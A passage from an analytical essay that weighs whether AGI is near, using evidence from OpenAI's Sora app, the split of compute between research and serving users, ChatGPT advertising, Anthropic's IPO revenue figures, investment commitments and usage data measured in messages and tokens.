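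OpenAI may also have closed Sora for simpler reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) points out that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI would probably not have dropped Sora so quickly if it had expected the app to have a big future. Sora was also a legal risk. AP (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted videos of figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. only after their families and an actors' union protested. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) adds that closing Sora removed a source of copyright claims before a possible public share offering.

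A failed product is the most convincing of these explanations. Altman said that the projects OpenAI gave up for GPT-3 had been working well, whereas Sora had lost half its users. OpenAI was short of compute, but Sora accounted for little of the demand. According to the research group Epoch AI, Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At $1 million a day, Sora would have used less than 1% of that, although new video models would have added to the cost. OpenAI could probably have found enough compute for Sora if the app had still been growing quickly.

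### Why a company that expects AGI might still build a video app

Altman answered the critics within days of the launch, in a post that Griffin quotes. He wrote that OpenAI needed capital to build AI that can do science, and that "almost all of our research effort" went into AGI. He added that new products could also make people smile and, he hoped, help pay for compute.

Sora was a poor source of revenue. Altman told Stratechery that no advertising model could cover the cost of people making memes for three friends, and that some users would have to pay for each video. But AI companies also raise money from investors, who may be impressed by a popular app, and OpenAI announced a $110 billion investment in early 2026. Altman's claim about research effort is at least consistent with the known figures. A year of Sora at $1 million a day would cost $365 million, about 4% of the roughly $9 billion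 OpenAI was projected to spend on compute for research and development in 2025.

A company can also expect AGI and prepare to be wrong. Leaders who give AGI a 60% chance of arriving within five years still need a business in case it doesn't, and they need to stay solvent until it does. Altman, a former start-up investor, described OpenAI as a series of bets on internal start-ups, with Sora as an example. A company that expects AGI could therefore still build a video feed as a hedge. Newport is partly right, though, because a company that was certain of AGI within a year would have little reason to hedge. Altman also said that he turned down dozens of product ideas, so OpenAI chose Sora over other possible bets.

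Some consumer products may help to build AGI. A web browser such as OpenAI's Atlas, which came out soon after Sora, can provide useful training data for agents by showing how people carry out tasks online. Video models may learn how physical objects behave. Bill Peebles of the Sora team also argued in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that releasing the technology in steps gives society time to adapt to it. These are better reasons to train and release a video model than to put a feed around it. They are also hard to reconcile with Brockman's view that the GPT models will lead to AGI and that Sora was on another branch. The argument about training data is convincing for the browser and for coding tools, but weak for Sora.

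Another suggestion is that OpenAI was building an "everything app". Altman said in October 2025 that most people would want a single AI service across their whole lives. That aim would give OpenAI a reason to try shopping, browsing, entertainment and office work. However, OpenAI kept Sora out of ChatGPT because people treat their chats as private. In 2026 it also left video out of the "superapp" that was to combine ChatGPT, its browser and its coding agent, Codex. The plan also fits either belief about AGI. Brockman calls the assistant at its centre a "personal AGI", but OpenAI could sell much the same app if AI improved slowly.

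Competition may explain the launch as well as the closure. Meta had just released Vibes, and a company that ignores its rivals' products can lose users it will need later. Stronger competition gives a company less freedom to act on its beliefs, so its products are weaker evidence of what it believes.

Advertising allows a rough test of this. In January 2026, soon after OpenAI announced that advertisements were coming to ChatGPT, Hassabis said he was surprised that it had moved so early. Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026) reports that he then thought AGI was five to ten years away, later than his peers at OpenAI and Anthropic did. If selling advertisements were a sign of doubt about AGI, Google should have been more eager than OpenAI to put them in its chatbot, but its Gemini app had none. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Still Not Coming To Gemini (Post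 ChatGPT Ads Announcement)* (2026) quotes Hassabis's explanation of OpenAI's move, "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue", and notes that Google's AI search results are full of advertisements, so Google could afford to wait. This is only one pair of companies, but here the need for money is a better predictor of which company puts advertisements in its chatbot than beliefs about AGI are.

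### How much the launch and the closure count

Suppose that a company expecting AGI soon has a 60% chance of launching products like Sora, and a company that doesn't expect it has an 80% chance. These figures are invented, chosen to give the replies above some weight while still taking Newport's argument seriously. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. Someone who began with even odds that OpenAI expected AGI soon should lower them to 0.75 to 1, a probability of about 43%.

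Newport's claim that a company expecting AGI "wouldn't" launch such products implies a much lower figure than 60%. At 5%, the ratio would be 1 to 16, and the probability would fall from 50% to about 6%. So the disagreement is almost entirely about how often a company that expects AGI would launch such products anyway. A figure of 5% looks far too low, because the company would still need capital and its forecasts would be uncertain.

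The same calculation applies to Sora's closure. Any company might have shut the app down once it was losing money and users. Suppose the chance of closure was 70% for a company expecting AGI soon, because it had an especially valuable use for the compute, and 50% for a company that wasn't. The ratio is 1.4, which raises the odds from 0.75 to 1.05, or a probability of 51%, so the two events roughly cancel out. The evidence would have been much stronger if OpenAI had closed a growing and profitable app to free compute for research.

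Newport wrote at the time that it hardly mattered whether Sora lasted, because he was struck that OpenAI had released it at all. He is right that the app's later failure does not change the motives for launching it. But he exaggerated when he wrote that Altman was "betting his company" on selling advertisements against such content, since OpenAI gave the app up after six months and kept testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Those tests are a better guide to its business.

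### How companies divide their compute

A company's budget should be a better sign of what it believes than any one product. Compute used to serve customers can't also be used to train new models. A company that expects AGI soon has a strong reason to favour research, because the reward for reaching AGI would be far greater than this year's sales.

The best public estimate of this division is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024. It is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors, which listed $3 billion for training models, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI's accounts spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, and so estimated that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Training and research compute together then come to $5 billion, or about 74% of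 the total. That is more than OpenAI's revenue that year, which was about $3.7 billion.

These figures are uncertain. The documents dated from September 2024 and included a projection for the last three months of the year. They also presumably left out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Including that spending would lower research's share of the total.

Nobody outside OpenAI has an equally direct figure for 2025, but a rough estimate is possible. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected research and development compute at about $9 billion. Brockman's $50 billion for 2026 was triple the company's 2025 spending, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. Research would then have been about 54% of the total.

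A second calculation gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference and earned $6 billion from August to December 2025. If that ratio held all year, the $12.7 billion of revenue that Read cites for 2025 would imply about $8.5 billion of inference spending and a research share of about 51%.

| OpenAI's compute | 2024 | 2025 (rough) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $5 billion | $9 billion |
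| Serving users | $1.8 billion | $8 billion |
| Share for research and development | 74% | 51–54% |

The share of compute for research fell because the compute used to serve users grew more than fourfold, while research compute nearly doubled. A company with a popular product has to run it, and the income helps pay for research, so the fall doesn't imply a loss of faith in AGI. A company that mainly wanted a profitable consumer app would have little reason to devote over half its compute to research, unless it feared that rivals' models would overtake its own. Because that fear is realistic, the split is only moderate evidence that OpenAI expects AGI soon.

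"Research and development" is also a broad category. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training of models it released. The rest went into experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. This split does not by itself show that OpenAI is doing research to reach AGI, because Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, with final training at about 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax. At MiniMax, one video model, Hailuo 02, accounted for about 40% of the compute for final training. Research spending can therefore include products, such as video models, that Newport thinks a company near AGI would avoid.

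More recent data do not settle the matter. Epoch AI now estimates the total compute of five leading developers, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, but its totals combine research, training and inference. Figures on staff are even scarcer. Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic, but could not separate the cost of its employees. Altman's statement about "almost all of our research effort" covers only researchers, not the people who work on products, sales and advertising. Audited accounts that showed research and inference separately for each year would be better evidence than interviews.

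### What a company believes and what is true

People at an AI company do not all believe the same thing about AGI. Altman told Stratechery that he had handed over product decisions to Simo and was spending most of his time on infrastructure. An executive whose job is to find popular products may launch a video app while researchers at the same company expect AGI in two years.

Brockman told Kantrowitz in April 2026 that OpenAI was 70–80% of the way to AGI, and that within a couple of years AI would handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. He admitted that where to draw the line was more a "vibe" than science. He and his colleagues have information that outsiders lack, including early results from unreleased models. But even apart from the need to raise money, they may be overconfident, because people who believe in AGI are more likely to join such companies. Altman promoted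 GPT-5 for months before its release, but Griffin found it weak and disappointing.

Newport trusts OpenAI's judgement when its products suggest doubt, but not when its leaders predict enormous change. This is partly reasonable, because products cost more to make than predictions and a company has no motive to exaggerate its doubts. But OpenAI also spends billions of dollars on research, and anyone who infers its beliefs from its conduct has to count that spending as evidence too.

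Even when the estimated probability that OpenAI expects AGI soon changes a lot, a forecast of AGI should change by less. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2031 if OpenAI expects it soon and a 20% chance if it does not. Someone who thinks the two beliefs equally likely should put the chance of AGI by 2031 at 30%. If the launch of Sora lowers the probability that OpenAI expects AGI soon to 43%, the forecast falls only to about 29%. On Newport's much stronger reading, which lowers that probability to 6%, the forecast falls to about 21%.

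## Where the money comes from

OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from businesses and very little from advertising. Their combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $27 billion. ChatGPT advertisements were then bringing in around $250 million a quarter, about 1% of that total. Revenue is better evidence than a product launch because it reflects what customers think AI is worth to them now. These figures are evidence against the idea that AI is already a medium funded by advertising, but they are weaker evidence about whether AGI is near.

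### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, the cheapest subscription. The advertisements are labeled and appear below answers. OpenAI promised that they would not influence answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics, and that it would not sell conversations to advertisers.

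*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how ChatGPT's advertisements are chosen. A language model infers what the user may want from several turns of the conversation. The system then runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning advertisement. If someone asks about walking routes in Scotland, then about rain in May, then about what to pack, a search engine given only the last question might advertise suitcases, while a system using the whole conversation could advertise a waterproof tent.

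Advertisers should pay more for that kind of knowledge, and at first they did. According to early press reports, they paid about $60 per thousand views, which is high by social media standards, but the price has since fallen.

On 31 August, OpenAI announced that its advertising business had reached an annualised run rate of $1 billion after 200 days. A run rate scales revenue from a recent short period up to a full year, so OpenAI was selling roughly $83 million of advertising a month. Days earlier, advertising agencies had complained that they were not seeing results (MediaPost, *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*, 2026). Even so, 100,000 advertisers had signed up by October (Forlini, *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, 2026).

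A billion dollars is small for an audience of this size. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research profile, so the run rate was about $1 per weekly user per year. Facebook earned about $16 per monthly user worldwide in 2016. ChatGPT's run rate was about 0.3% of the roughly $295 billion in advertising revenue that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported for 2025.

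ChatGPT's figure is low mainly because its users see so few advertisements. At $60 per thousand views, $1 billion buys about 17 billion views a year, or one per weekly user every three weeks. Even at $20 per thousand, the average user would see only one a week, fewer than a television viewer sees in a single break. OpenAI could therefore multiply its advertising revenue by showing its existing users more advertisements, though it would risk annoying them.

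Other advertising businesses have started small and grown quickly. Google took about three years to reach $1 billion a year from advertising. OpenAI reached that pace in under seven months, though it started with a far larger audience. If it earned $16 a year from each weekly user, as Facebook did from each monthly user in 2016, it would take in about $16 billion a year, roughly a third of its current revenue from all sources. ChatGPT could plausibly reach that level by 2031, so its current advertising revenue is only weak evidence against a large advertising business later.

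Like ChatGPT, Google's AI search results carry advertisements, and Meta uses AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Neither company's accounts separate the revenue that AI adds from the revenue the company would have earned anyway. Most of Google's search advertising revenue existed before chatbots did, so counting all of it as AI revenue exaggerates how much of AI's cost advertising covers. That revenue is better evidence that AI improves an existing medium than that AI has become a new one.

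### Anthropic's business customers

Anthropic earns more than OpenAI and sells no advertising. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, gave investors the most detailed account yet of its finances. Companies can be sued for false statements in a prospectus, so its figures are more reliable than leaks to the press. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no sign in the prospectus of a plan to sell advertisements. Anthropic had earlier paid for a Super Bowl campaign promising that its chatbot, Claude, would stay ad-free.

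Rijo gives Anthropic's revenue up to June 2026, and Sacra gives the third quarter from an amended prospectus.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | first year of sales |
| 2024 | $386 million | 841% |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 1,088% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% on the quarter |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% on the quarter |
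| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% on the quarter |

The table also shows how misleading a run rate can be. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, but its full-year revenue was half that because it sold much less earlier in the year.

Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning that "we do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates", which the company attributes to the early stage of the market. Such warnings are routine in prospectuses, but Anthropic's growth was already slowing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue nearly fivefold in a year. Sacra's estimates suggest that growth then slowed further, with the run rate rising 23% in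 about three months, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from large customers. In the year to September, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each, averaging about $2.2 million. Together they supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, who spent an average of about $230 a year, or $19 a month. That is close to the $20 monthly price of Claude's basic subscription and to what a household might pay for streaming. Anthropic therefore has something like a consumer business, but it is the smaller part of the company's revenue, and many of those 40 million customers are probably small firms or people who use Claude for work.

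Anthropic also differs from a medium in how its customers pay. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of its revenue came from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions. A firm that gives Claude twice as much work pays about twice as much, while a television viewer pays the same however long they watch. Existing customers did give Claude more work. Sacra estimates Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much as before.

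Some of the money comes from coding. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its programming agent, Claude Code, had run-rate revenue above $2.5 billion, more than half of it from business use. That was under a fifth of the company's total, although many customers also write code with Claude through other companies' products.

Claude has a small audience for the revenue it earns. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026 and 36.6% would use ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 70% higher than OpenAI's, even though Claude's forecast audience was about a seventh of ChatGPT's. In an advertising business, a company with so much smaller an audience would normally earn much less than its rival.

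Part of that gap may come from accounting. A company that sells through a cloud marketplace may record the full price or only the share it keeps, depending on the contract. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic records the full price and those companies keep a fifth of it, a figure chosen only for illustration, counting only Anthropic's share would lower its revenue by about 10%, still leaving it well ahead of OpenAI.

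Some of the revenue may also be temporary. Fried reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of the revenue, and that 5% to 7% came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's rules. Some outside experts suspect that many of these rule-breaking customers were querying Claude in bulk to train rival models.

### OpenAI's two kinds of customer

OpenAI is a better test of whether AI will mainly be a consumer medium, because it has the largest chatbot audience and consumers supplied about 60% of its revenue at the start of 2026. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that business revenue had passed consumer revenue. OpenAI had not expected the two to be level until the end of the year, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report.

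OpenAI's business revenue grew by 32% in July alone, faster than its consumer revenue, though sources disagree on how much faster. IT之家 reports that consumer revenue grew by 20%, but 杨, in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*, gives 20% as the growth of the whole company. If 杨 is right and business and consumer revenue were about equal in June, consumer revenue grew by only about 8% in July.

In November, Friar said that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue had risen by nearly 50% to $10 billion and that its business side had doubled, according to 财联社's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). Total revenue must therefore have risen by about $3.3 billion, from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter. If consumer revenue did not fall, business revenue rose by at most $3.3 billion, and because it doubled, it reached at most $6.7 billion. Business customers therefore supplied at most about two thirds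 of third-quarter revenue, and consumers supplied at least $3.3 billion. Nearly all of the consumer money must have come from subscriptions, since advertising brought in only about $250 million a quarter.

Reports of OpenAI's total revenue have been unreliable. On 29 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) put annual recurring revenue at close to $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. A source told Reuters, in *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*, that OpenAI had given investors the lower figure for September, and that it was lower than the company had signalled earlier. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) attributes the difference to the method of calculation rather than to lost sales. The lower figure fits Friar's $10 billion for the quarter, which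 implies $40 billion a year, because September would have been above that average if sales were rising through the quarter.

OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing for at least two months. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) also reports quarterly revenue nearly 20% below the company's projections. Two months is a short time, and use can rise without raising revenue if prices fall. But people who expect AGI by 2031 generally expect the leading companies' revenue to keep multiplying, so a long pause at $50 billion would be evidence against their forecast.

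The split between business and consumer revenue also doesn't match the split between work and leisure. A freelance translator who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT counts as a consumer, and Emarketer found that more than 60% of American AI users use AI for work. A company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models counts as a business customer, even though people use the app for companionship. Since so many people use chatbots for work, the first kind of case probably accounts for more revenue. If so, consumer revenue overstates how much people pay for AI as a pastime.

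### What the investment has to earn

AI companies have committed to spending far more than they now earn. According to Nolan, Anthropic has signed about $895.4 billion of commitments, most of them for compute and infrastructure. According to Sacra, about $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. About $447.5 billion falls due before 2031, an average of about $105 billion a year, and nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

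At the end of September, Anthropic's customers were contracted to pay it another $13.8 billion, about 1.5% of what Anthropic had itself committed to spend. Fried notes that many customers pay only for what they use and can leave, while Anthropic must make minimum payments for compute even if it doesn't need the capacity. But some of Anthropic's own commitments are less binding than they appear. Either side can end its deal with Elon Musk's SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with 90 days' notice.

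Anthropic can meet its near-term bills. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November it priced its shares at $83, which raised about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Its operations also roughly broke even in the third quarter, with an operating loss of $567 million on $17 billion of revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, observes that by June the company had spent very little of the money it had raised. He also describes its central plan as using AI to automate AI research, which would need a great deal of compute.

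OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, about as much as its annualised revenue. Blake, summarising the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI expects to spend about $278 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030.

The largest spenders are the technology companies that build data centres. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta announced plans for a combined total of roughly $650 billion in capital spending that year. Much of this money comes from advertising, which supplies most of Alphabet's revenue and nearly all of Meta's. Google and Amazon also own stakes in Anthropic and are its two largest suppliers of compute. Advertising therefore already helps pay for AI, through these companies' investment rather than through ads in AI products.

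For advertising to repay the investment too, it would have to earn about $860 billion a year on top of the cost of electricity, staff and research. This rough estimate assumes that the companies spend $650 billion every year, that investors want a return of 10% a year, and that the equipment lasts five years, about the useful life of an AI chip. Each year's spending must then earn about $171 billion a year for five years, and five years' worth of equipment will be in use at once.

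World advertising revenue was about $1.1 trillion in 2025, according to the advertising group WPP, so AI would need about three quarters of it. Television, newspapers, social networks and existing search engines would have to share the rest. At 7% growth a year, world advertising would add about $460 billion in five years. AI would need nearly twice that, so even capturing all the growth would not be enough.

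Workers' pay worldwide is a much larger source. The International Labour Organization estimates that workers, including the self-employed, receive a little over half of world output, or about $60 trillion a year. That is more than 50 times the advertising market. The technology analyst Ben Bajarin, whom Fried quotes, puts spending on business software outside China at almost $1.5 trillion.

| Source of revenue | Size per year | Share needed to provide $860 billion |
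|---|---|---|
| World advertising | $1.1 trillion | about 75% |
| Business software outside China | $1.5 trillion | about 57% |
| World pay | $60 trillion | about 1.4% |

These shares are too high to the extent that the data centres also serve ordinary cloud computing and existing advertising. But if only half of the spending were for AI, it would still need well over a third of the world's advertising revenue. Investors spending this much must be counting on AI to do work for firms, because a new entertainment medium could not repay them.

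Investors may be wrong. British investors lost heavily on railways after the boom of the 1840s, although the railways changed the country. Jonathan Tower, an investor whom Forlini quotes, thinks AI could be the most consequential technology of our lifetimes and still produce some of the worst investment losses of a generation. High spending is therefore evidence of what investors expect, and only indirectly of what AI will be able to do.

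### Software budgets and wages

Repaying the investment would not require AGI. AI could bring in revenue equal to 1.4% of world pay by taking over a small part of many jobs, or by being sold to firms as a tool that makes their staff more productive. Either would fit the normal technology view. Comparing individual firms' spending on AI with their spending on staff would help distinguish that view from imminent AGI.

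Large companies still spend very little on AI. According to Fried, half of the 500 largest American companies each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but those payments made up less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter. Most large companies spend many times more than that on staff, so these firms are buying AI on the scale of a software product rather than a workforce.

Low spending on AI is weaker evidence against AGI than it first appears, because AI may be much cheaper than the people it replaces. Anthropic charges $4 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that its Opus 5.5 model reads and $20 for every million it writes. An agent that read five million tokens and wrote 200,000 while fixing a program would cost $24. If a programmer would have charged $500 for the same job, Anthropic would earn about 5% of that. Competition could push that share lower, since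 rivals can undercut any price well above the cost of compute. Firms could in principle hand over a large share of their intellectual work while AI companies earned only a small share of what people had been paid to do it.

Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold in 2024 and again in 2025, and it will do so again in 2026 if fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's. Business software has rarely if ever grown so fast at this scale. Some of that speed has ordinary causes. Anthropic started from almost nothing, coding tools improved suddenly, and firms can buy through cloud accounts they already have. OpenAI's growth paused in the autumn, which shows that demand does not rise smoothly.

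Suppose, using invented figures, that this record of very fast growth followed by some slowing was 60% likely if AGI arrives by 2031 and 40% likely if the normal technology view is right. The record would then be 1.5 times as likely under AGI, so someone who began with odds of 1 to 3 (25%) on AGI against the normal technology view should move to 1 to 2 (33%).

The source of the revenue is stronger evidence on whether AI will mainly be a consumer medium. The chance that businesses would supply most of the revenue in 2026 is about 80% under either of the other two views, but perhaps 30% under the consumer-medium view. The 30% allows for advertising, which usually arrives late and then grows quickly. On these estimates, the fact that businesses do supply most of the revenue favours each of the other views over the consumer-medium view by a ratio of about 2.7. The ratio would have been smaller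 in January, when consumers still supplied most of OpenAI's revenue.

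## What people use AI for

Businesses supply most of the leading AI companies' revenue, but only 32.2% of messages on ChatGPT's individual plans in September 2026 were for work. That low share is what we would expect if AI were mainly a consumer medium, but it excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also counts a request for a recipe the same as a request for a business plan. AI looks much more like a tool for work when use is measured by the amount of text that models process.

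### How OpenAI classified the messages

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of ChatGPT's records. The team of OpenAI staff and academic economists sampled about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025 and took one message from each. The sample covered adults logged in to free or individually paid accounts. It left out deleted conversations and people who had refused to let OpenAI train models on their messages.

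None of the researchers read the messages. A program removed names and other identifying details, and a language model then labelled each message. The model used up to ten earlier messages as context, because a message such as "10 more" would be impossible to classify alone. It followed written instructions with examples to decide whether a message was about work. Rewriting a complaint to human resources counted as work, but asking whether ice reduces pimples did not. The model's labels mostly agreed with human ones on a public set of chatbot conversations. They are still guesses about purpose, because a teacher who asks about the French Revolution may be preparing a lesson or settling an argument.

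The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages also grew, from 213 million a day to 716 million, but non-work messages increased eightfold to 1.9 billion. The shift came mainly from existing users changing what they asked for, and much less from new users with different habits.

About 77% of ChatGPT messages fell under three topics. The largest was practical guidance, which means advice fitted to the person, such as a training plan for a runner. It includes tutoring and teaching, which made up 10.2% of all messages. Another was seeking information, which covers questions with the same answer for everyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. The third was writing, and about two thirds of those messages asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text the user supplied. If ChatGPT is a medium, these uses make it more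 like a search engine or a reference library than television.

### The newest figures

OpenAI now regularly publishes figures under the name Signals, based on a million messages a month and the same classification instructions. The table uses numbers from Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026).

| Share of messages on individual ChatGPT plans | July 2024 | September 2026 |
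|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |

*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one message in five now seeks information, roughly the same share as writing. OpenAI revised the figures for earlier months when it enlarged the sample, so the new figures do not continue the 2025 series. The non-work share was 73% in June 2025 in the old series and 67.8% in September 2026 in the new one, but this difference is not evidence that people now use ChatGPT more for work.

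OpenAI warns in *Signals individual data* (2026) that the figures probably understate business and technical use. When an employer buys business accounts, its staff's work messages drop out of the data, while their personal messages may remain. The measured share of work use then falls even if staff use AI more at work. Programmers' messages also drop out when they move from ChatGPT to Codex, which probably explains part of the fall in technical help. Chatterji and colleagues found that existing users changed their habits, but those users may also have moved their work elsewhere.

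Personal use is heaviest on the ChatGPT plans where OpenAI shows advertisements. About three quarters of messages on the free plan and 57.6% of those on the Go subscription are unrelated to work, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026). Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) argued in February that more personal use makes ChatGPT a better place to advertise. This part of OpenAI's business fits well with the expectation that near-term AI will mainly be a new consumer medium.

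Anthropic's customers are mainly businesses, but a large share of conversations with its Claude.ai chatbot are personal. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use rose from 35% of conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Work use barely changed, from 46% to 45%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Anthropic attributes some of the change to winter holidays and an influx of casual users.

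Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) breaks down usage by hour. Personal conversations make up about 35% of the total on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peak at about 5 a.m.

All these figures come from companies that choose what to publish, and outsiders can check them only by asking users for their records. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same main title as the OpenAI paper, collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A program on each participant's device removed names and contact details before upload. Unlike single messages, complete histories show how a person's use changes over time. However, the researchers recruited participants through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, whose users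 may use chatbots unusually often for work.

### Messages, people and tokens

An agent may work for hours on one request, so counting requests can be a misleading way to measure how computing is used. Imagine a small AI service that handles 1,000 requests a day. Most are personal questions, some are short work questions, and ten are for an agent to build or repair software. A personal chat uses 1,000 tokens, a work chat 2,000 and an agent task 500,000. Users spend five minutes on each chat and ten minutes on each agent task, giving instructions and checking the work.

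| | Requests | Share of requests | Share of tokens | Share of users' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal chats | 700 | 70% | 11% | 69% |
| Work chats | 290 | 29% | 9% | 29% |
| Agent tasks | 10 | 1% | 80% | 2% |

This service is mainly a consumer product when usage is measured by requests or users' time, but mainly a tool for automated software work when usage is measured by tokens. An advertiser would care about users' time, because an agent working alone does not look at advertisements. An engineer planning a data centre would care about tokens.

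Usage records show the same pattern. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares the output of Codex and ChatGPT in the four weeks to 11 June 2026. Fewer than 1% of people on individual plans used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the tokens that the two products generated on those plans. The average Codex user on those plans therefore got at least about 20 times as many tokens from Codex as the average user got from ChatGPT. Among business customers, 17.3% of users used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the tokens.

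Averaging across users can hide this concentration. Suppose three engineers each generate 1,000 tokens in ChatGPT and a fourth generates 50,000 in Codex. Codex's share is 0% for three of them and 100% for the fourth, an average of 25%, although it produced 94% of the group's tokens. Johnston and colleagues found a similar gap among engineers at OpenAI's business customers, where Codex's share was 26.8% for the average engineer but 88.3% of all engineers' tokens combined. The lower figure is better for judging how widely agents have spread, and the higher one for judging how computing is used.

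AI use is also concentrated in certain firms. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the 10% of firms that use AI most generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as typical firms in June, up from 2.6 times in January. The normal technology view predicts this unevenness.

Token counts are also an imperfect measure of computing, because a large model uses more computing per token than a small one. Anthropic found that Opus, then its most capable line of models in general use, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of ordinary Claude conversations. Token counts therefore probably understate agents' share of computing.

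Tokens are an even worse measure of value. The median member of OpenAI's legal staff generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but presumably did not do 13 times as much legal work. Hours worked by agents have a similar problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

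The size of the tasks people give AI is more informative about AGI. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request to Codex. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. Growth of this kind is expected if AGI will arrive by 2031, but also under the normal technology view if tools for programmers are improving quickly. If it is 70% likely under the AGI view and 50% likely under the normal technology view, the likelihood ratio is 1.4 in favor of AGI by 2031. The ratio should not be much higher, because the study measured what people asked Codex to do and not whether it succeeded.

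In OpenAI departments such as law and recruiting, Codex's share of tokens rose from about 20% to 75% within a month in spring 2026. This shows that office workers don't always need years to adopt a new tool, though few employers have staff who know AI so well, give them unlimited free use and run a company-wide campaign to adopt it.

### Company and role play

Companionship accounts for a small share of ChatGPT messages. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% and games and role play at 0.4%. The share may have grown since, but in the September 2026 data, all kinds of self-expression, including greetings, and messages the classifier could not place together made up only about a sixth of the total.

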